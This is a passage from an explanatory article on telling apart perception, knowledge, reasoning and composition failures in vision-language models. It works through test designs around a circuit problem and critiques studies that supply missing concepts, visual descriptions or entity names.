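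The studies therefore disagree partly about what counts as seeing. A model can fail by misreading one of two numbers, drawing a box in the wrong place, omitting a detail or naming the wrong theorem. The material also matters, since Ding and colleagues found that different remedies worked on different benchmarks. None of these results shows how often VLMs in general fail because of perception, and the StateLens results come only from models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

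### What can go wrong with the labels

A description of a diagram can do some of the reasoning for the model even if it never mentions a theorem. In a circuit problem, "The 6-ohm and 3-ohm resistors are in parallel" already applies one of the concepts on the checklist, whereas "The 6-ohm and 3-ohm resistors each connect point X to point Y" leaves the model to work out that they are in parallel.

Removing the image is also important, because a model that has both the image and the text can use either. When Wang and colleagues left the chart in place and supplied false values in the text, Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer that followed from the false values on 45.7% of the questions.

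If a model fails several tests, the order in which the tester considers them determines the label. Qwen2.5-VL made 393 Direct errors on the StateLens charts. It failed only Extract on 106 of these questions, only Solve on 91, both on 38 and neither on 158. Wang and colleagues consider Extract first, so the 38 count as failures to see:

| | Extract considered first | Solve considered first |
| --- | --- | --- |
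| Seeing | 144 (37%) | 106 (27%) |
| Solving | 91 (23%) | 129 (33%) |
| Composition | 158 (40%) | 158 (40%) |

Chung and colleagues avoid the problem by giving errors of both kinds a category of their own.

Like a missed concept, a failed test doesn't prove that the weakness it reveals caused the error. Qwen3.5 failed Extract on 128 chart questions and got 97 of them wrong in the Direct test. But it still got 28.4% of questions wrong when it passed both other tests, so it might have gotten about 36 of the 128 wrong even if it had read the values correctly. Misreading would then account for about 61 of its 370 errors, or 16%, compared with 26% if all 97 errors are attributed to it.

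Inconsistency can look like a composition failure too. If a model passes each of the three tests 90% of the time and the results are independent, it will fail Direct on 10% of the questions where it passes the other two. The composition failure rates on the human-written chart questions were 10.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.1% for Molmo, so they could reflect little more than inconsistency.

Exact lists of visual facts exist only for some images. Charts are drawn from data, and software can generate geometry diagrams and simple scenes from a specification. Nobody can list everything relevant in a painting or an X-ray with the same confidence. When Chung and colleagues extended their method to other kinds of images, they started with about 2,000 problems and ended up with 107. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left out puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes because a description would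 either lose too much information or give away the answer. Tools for manipulating images helped OpenAI's o3 most on those puzzles, raising its score on rotation puzzles with natural images from 40.2% to 91.8%.

### A set of tests for one question

For a question like the one about the circuit, a tester can combine the checklist with the other tests. The tester runs each step several times, each time in a new conversation with the same settings.

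1. **Ask the benchmark question** with its image, and record the number the model reaches. Allow written working if the model would normally use it.
2. **Ask the concept questions** without the image.
3. **Ask for the visual facts.** Show the image and the question, and ask for the battery's voltage, each resistance and the points that each component connects. Tell the model not to solve the problem.
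4. **Replace the image with a correct description** that uses no terms from the checklist, and ask the benchmark question again.
5. **Replace that description with the model's own list of facts** from step 3.
6. **Change one fact in the image**, and repeat steps 1 and 3.

If the model usually gets the benchmark question wrong, steps 2 to 4 suggest a cause:

| Concept questions | Visual facts | Answer from the description | Likely cause |
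| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All right | Some wrong | Right | Perception |
| All right | All right | Wrong | Reasoning, or not knowing the method |
| All right | All right | Right | Composition |
| Some wrong | All right | Wrong | Missing knowledge, perhaps with faulty reasoning |
| Some wrong | All right | Right | Composition; the missed concept may be unnecessary |
| Some wrong | Some wrong | Right | Perception; the missed concept may be unnecessary |
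| Either | Some wrong | Wrong | More than one problem |

In the last row, the tester should record every failed test instead of choosing one label.

Step 5 can show whether a misreading explains the model's answer. A model that misreads the 4-ohm resistor as 1 ohm and does everything else correctly will get 48 watts. If it gives 48 watts both from the image and from its own list, the misreading is very likely the cause. If it gives 108 watts from the image, it probably also has another problem, such as using the battery's full voltage in the formula for power.

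Step 6 shows whether the model's answer depends on what it reads from the image. If the label on the battery changes from 18 volts to 9, the correct answer falls from 12 watts to 3, and the answer from a model that wrongly uses the full voltage will fall from 108 watts to 27. If a model reports the new voltage correctly in step 3 but keeps its old answer, it has read the new value but not used it in the calculation.

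## Supplying the missing concept to test the diagnosis

If a model got a question wrong because it lacked a concept, stating that concept in the prompt should lead to the right answer. If the model knew the concept but reasoned badly or misread the image, stating it should help little. This is a stronger test than comparing failure rates across questions, because the only difference is the sentence added to the same question.

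### Four versions of one question

Adding the concept and asking again isn't enough to test the diagnosis. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time will often get it right on a second try without help, and extra text can change a model's answers whatever the text is about. The tester therefore needs four versions of the question and should run each several times in new conversations.

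Suppose a model gets the circuit question wrong, fails the concept question about combined resistance in parallel, and passes the one about Ohm's law:

| Version | Sentence added before the question |
| --- | --- |
| No addition | None |
| Missed concept | The combined resistance of parallel resistors is the reciprocal of the sum of the reciprocals of their resistances. |
| Irrelevant concept | The pressure a liquid exerts at any depth is the depth times the liquid's density times gravitational acceleration. |
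| Known concept | The voltage across a resistor is the current that flows through that resistor multiplied by its own resistance. |

All three sentences have 18 words, state a general law and contain no numbers from the question. The results could follow several patterns:

| Which additions raise accuracy | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Only the missed concept | Missing knowledge, or a hint that only this sentence gives |
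| The missed and known concepts, about equally | A reminder of the topic or method |
| All three, about equally | The extra text itself, whatever it says |
| None | Faulty reasoning, a misread image, a composition failure or another missing concept |

If the irrelevant sentence lowers accuracy, the tester should compare the version that states the missed concept with the version that contains the irrelevant sentence, because stating the concept adds the same distraction. If the model missed several concepts, one version should state all of them, since stating only one may not be enough.

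The wrong answers are informative too. A model that treats the side-by-side resistors as one 9-ohm resistor will get about 51.8 watts. If it usually gives 51.8 watts without the rule and 12 watts with it, missing knowledge very likely caused the error.

### Why stating a known concept can help

Besides supplying knowledge, a statement suggests a method by picking out one concept from the hundreds in a physics course. The sentence about parallel resistors also implies that the circuit probably contains some, which a model might have missed in the diagram. Such a statement could therefore correct an error in reasoning or perception even if the model already knew the rule.

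The version with Ohm's law only partly controls for this, because Ohm's law gives away less about the solution. A useful further check is to state relevant concepts on questions where the model already knows all of them. The gain there shows how much a reminder is worth:

effect of the knowledge = gain where the concept was missing − gain where the model knew it

In the earlier example of 200 questions, the comparison of failure rates predicted that supplying the missing concepts would repair about 25 failures. Suppose that stating the concepts raises the number of right answers from 25 to 55 on the 95 questions with a missed concept, and that reminders raise it from 55 to 65 on the other 105. The gains are 31.6 and 9.5 percentage points, so the knowledge itself accounts for about 22 points, or 21 of the 95 questions, which is close to the prediction. This calculation assumes that reminders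 help equally in both groups, which may not be true if one group has harder questions.

The statement should also be worded so that it doesn't give away the answer. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of small reasoning models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved each problem and then wrote a hint. It was instructed not to include the answer, equivalent expressions or any intermediate result that would make the answer trivial. A search of the hints for the correct answer found four matches, all coincidental, such as a number in a chemical name.

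A search like this can't detect an answer that is worded differently. For mathematical problems, the hints described the main strategy instead of a missing fact. If such a hint corrects an answer, the model may have lacked the strategy rather than a concept.

### Supplied knowledge on science questions

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) supplied models with knowledge for science questions without images. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through each question and then extract general facts from its own reasoning. They gave two smaller models each question with these facts placed before it. They also tested versions of those models that they had trained on examples of R1's reasoning in mathematics and science.

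As a control, they supplied each model with facts extracted from its own reasoning. These are the results on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | Nothing added | Its own facts | R1's facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| The same, with reasoning training | 40.8% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| The same, with reasoning training | 39.4% | 39.4% | 54.7% |

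R1's facts helped both original models more than the reasoning training did. They also helped the trained models about as much as the original ones, so better reasoning did not make the extra knowledge redundant. Giving the original models their own facts made no significant difference. For the trained models, the paper lists identical averages with and without their own facts, so it may have measured only one of the two.

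Li and colleagues point out that a model might have known these facts without recalling them at the right moment, so the gains don't show that the facts were missing. To investigate, they wrote multiple-choice questions about facts taken from the reasoning of a version of Qwen trained only on mathematics. On the facts for MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark, the original Qwen answered 82.5% correctly and the mathematics version 81.5%, so the training had apparently not added these facts.

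Yet the original Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro with the mathematics version's facts and 59.0% with its own. Some of this gain could come from facts it didn't know, but it probably knew most of them, and a better reasoner had chosen which ones to mention. R1's facts raised the score to 68.9%, a gain of 9.8 points over Qwen's own facts and just over twice the gain from the mathematics version's facts. A five-point gain from stating concepts therefore doesn't establish that the model lacked them.

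Li and colleagues also checked whether the facts gave away solutions. They mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. They take the remaining gains as evidence that the facts supply general knowledge. But the mixture still included the original facts and any clues they contained. A version with only the other questions' facts would have been a better control.

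One of the paper's examples shows why clues are a concern. A question about a gene therapy asks which of four structures, including R-loops, is not involved. A fact extracted from Qwen's reasoning reads, "The process of using Morpholino to induce exon skipping does not involve R-loops." Morpholino is the drug in the question, so the fact answers the question rather than supplying general knowledge.

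Li and colleagues report reviewing facts from 300 reasoning samples by hand and finding no leaked answers. Giving a model its own facts didn't change its results, which they also treat as a sign that nothing leaked. But that check can't detect this kind of leak, because a model given its own answer will probably just repeat it.

### Knowledge points on school exams

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on VLMs in *MDK12-Bench*, a benchmark of 141,320 school exam questions in six subjects. About 45% of the questions include images. Each question is linked to one or more of 6,225 "knowledge points", such as a theorem or a chemical process.

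To supply the relevant knowledge, researchers had the model expand the question's knowledge points into one or two sentences of theory and then answer the question with that text in the prompt. Average gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o were 6.9 points on easy exams, 6.0 on medium ones and 2.1 on hard ones.

The gain on hard exams was small even though the models had plenty of errors to correct. In the benchmark's main results, the two models average about 63% on easy exams and 57% on hard ones across the six subjects. If they started from similar scores in this test, supplying the knowledge points removed about 19% of the errors on easy exams but only 5% on hard ones.

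Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning, not factual knowledge, limits performance on the harder exams. That is plausible and resembles the result in WE-MATH, where descriptions of concepts reduced only the failures that Qiao and colleagues had attributed to missing knowledge. But the method provides little help to a model that lacks a concept, because the model has to write the explanation itself. If it doesn't know the theory behind a knowledge point, it will probably explain it badly.

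The test is therefore closer to reminding the models of concepts than to supplying missing ones. The gain may be small on harder exams because they involve more concepts that the models can't explain, or because the models misread the images. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a version of the test with irrelevant knowledge points, so even the gains on easier exams may come partly from the extra step of writing before answering.

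### Supplying visual facts as well

A tester can also supply the visual facts in the same experiment, so that each condition gives the model the concept, the visual facts, both, or neither. Xu, Li and Ma (2026) used this design in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* on a made-up task with 72 items.

Each item has 16 images. One is a codebook that assigns two-letter codes to colors and head shapes, and another shows two characters holding different objects. The model has to find both characters, identify their colors and head shapes, look up the codes and write a code name for each character. The codes change from item to item, so no model can learn them in advance.

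The researchers added a transcript of the codebook, a description of the two characters, both, or neither, and always left the images in place. These are the shares of correct answers, regardless of format:

| Model | Neither | Codebook text | Description of the characters | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | 48.6% | 52.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
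| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.0% | 27.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

The models mainly struggled to find and describe the characters. Once they had that information, they could nearly always read the codebook and apply it. Because the codebook was already among the images, this doesn't test whether a model lacks general knowledge. Someone testing a checklist's diagnosis would supply the missed concept instead of the codebook text.

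Xu and colleagues also counted the individual answers that changed. Over the 216 pairs of answers, the codebook text corrected 19 wrong answers and made 18 right ones wrong, for a net gain of one. The description corrected 113 and made none wrong. A tester should report both counts, because an average close to zero can result from many changes in both directions, and the 19 corrections alone would have made the codebook text look useful.

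Adding the codebook text also reduced how often Claude followed the required answer format, from 88.9% of the time to 50.0%. When the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors, the text appeared to lower average accuracy by 6 points. They suggest that future work also test irrelevant text of the same length, to measure how much any added text affects the answers.

### Naming the entity

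Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (*Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, 2026) first diagnosed each failure and then supplied the matching help. Their questions ask for a fact about something in a picture, such as where an insect is native to, and come from two datasets. PopVQA covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the other covers plants and animals in iNaturalist photographs. They removed yes/no questions, either-or questions and any question that at least one of their four VLMs could answer with a blank image, which left 6,979 of the original 10,700.

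They sorted each model's answers with a decision tree:

1. **Does the model recognize the entity?** They asked whether the picture shows the entity, using its correct name, and then asked again with three wrong names. The model had to say yes to the correct name and no to all three others. Otherwise, they labeled the case "unknown entity".
2. **Does it answer the original question?** If so, they labeled the case "success".
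3. **Does it answer when the question names the entity?** For example, they replaced "What year was this actor born?" with "What year was Tom Cruise born?" and kept the picture. If the model now got it right, they used the label "unrecallable fact". If it still got it wrong, they used "unknown fact".

A separate label, "visual-evidence failure", covers pictures that they blurred and compressed until the model no longer recognized the entity.

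In one example, a model confirmed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but said that the insect was native to the East Coast of North America. If the model answers correctly when the question names the moth, it had learned the fact but didn't recall it when shown the picture. Vo and colleagues cite a possible explanation from earlier research, which found that VLMs can identify an entity too late in their internal processing to retrieve facts about it.

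The table gives the ranges across the four models, without the artificially degraded pictures:

| Result | Plants and animals | PopVQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Success | At most 20.8% | At most 34.9% |

The success rates are low partly because the researchers removed every question that a model could answer without the picture.

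The three wrong names make the recognition test fairly strict. A model that always says yes will fail, and one that answers at random will pass only one time in 16. But the researchers chose the wrong names at random from the same broad group, such as insects. A model that can tell a moth from a beetle or a grasshopper might therefore pass without being able to identify the particular moth. Naming the moth would then give the model information it lacked, even though the case would be labelled "unrecallable fact".

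Inconsistent answers could also inflate that category. If a model got each version of a question right 20% of the time, independently, it would fail the original and pass the named version 16% of the time, even if naming the entity made no difference. Real answers are usually more consistent than that, so chance probably explains only part of the 13–21%. Vo and colleagues didn't ask the named version when the model got the original right, so they can't say how often naming the entity turned a right answer into a wrong one.

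How much a name helps also depends on the question. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), naming the entity improved performance by about 39% on questions that draw on facts commonly found in text, but by only about 1% on questions about the entity's fine visual details, which text often omits.

### Matching the help to the diagnosis

Vo and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal activity before it answered. GPT-5 supplied help according to the prediction:

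- **Visual-evidence failure:** a repaired picture.
- **Unknown entity:** the entity's name and a short description.
- **Unrecallable fact:** a rewritten question with the model's own name for the entity, but no new facts.
- **Unknown fact:** one to three facts relevant to the question.

If the classifiers predicted success, the original answer stood. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points:

| Model | Plants and animals | PopVQA |
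| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 10.1% → 46.6% | 31.0% → 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.8% → 39.6% | 31.5% → 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 6.3% → 45.6% | 30.1% → 64.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 12.1% → 45.5% | 21.9% → 55.1% |

These large gains are weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. The largest share usually came from questions predicted to involve an unknown fact, for which GPT-5 was instructed to provide "factual evidence for answering the question". For a question about where the temple tree frog lives, the most relevant fact is that it lives in Taiwan, so supplying the missing knowledge means supplying the answer. In the circuit question, by contrast, a model that receives the parallel rule still has to read the diagram and do the calculation.

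The classifiers were also poor at telling unknown facts from unrecallable ones. The best scored 53.5 on average, compared with 49.8 for random guessing. They were better at predicting whether a model recognized the entity and whether it would answer correctly. But the choice between supplying facts and only naming the entity was little better than a guess. This suggests that much of the gain came from GPT-5's knowledge, not from matching the help to the cause.

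Vo and colleagues compare matched help only with no help, so their results can't show whether the matching added anything. If supplying GPT-5's facts alone for every question also raised Gemma's accuracy on PopVQA to 64%, the diagnosis would have made no difference to accuracy. Randomly assigning the four kinds of help in the same proportions would be another useful comparison. Ding and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they tried both of their remedies on each group of questions.

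Vo and colleagues describe their labels as results of particular tests on particular models, which should not "be interpreted as causal ground truth". They acknowledge that a model may recognize an entity too vaguely to answer a question about it, and that naming the entity may not fully separate missing knowledge from failed recall. They call the experiment with matched help a proof of concept.
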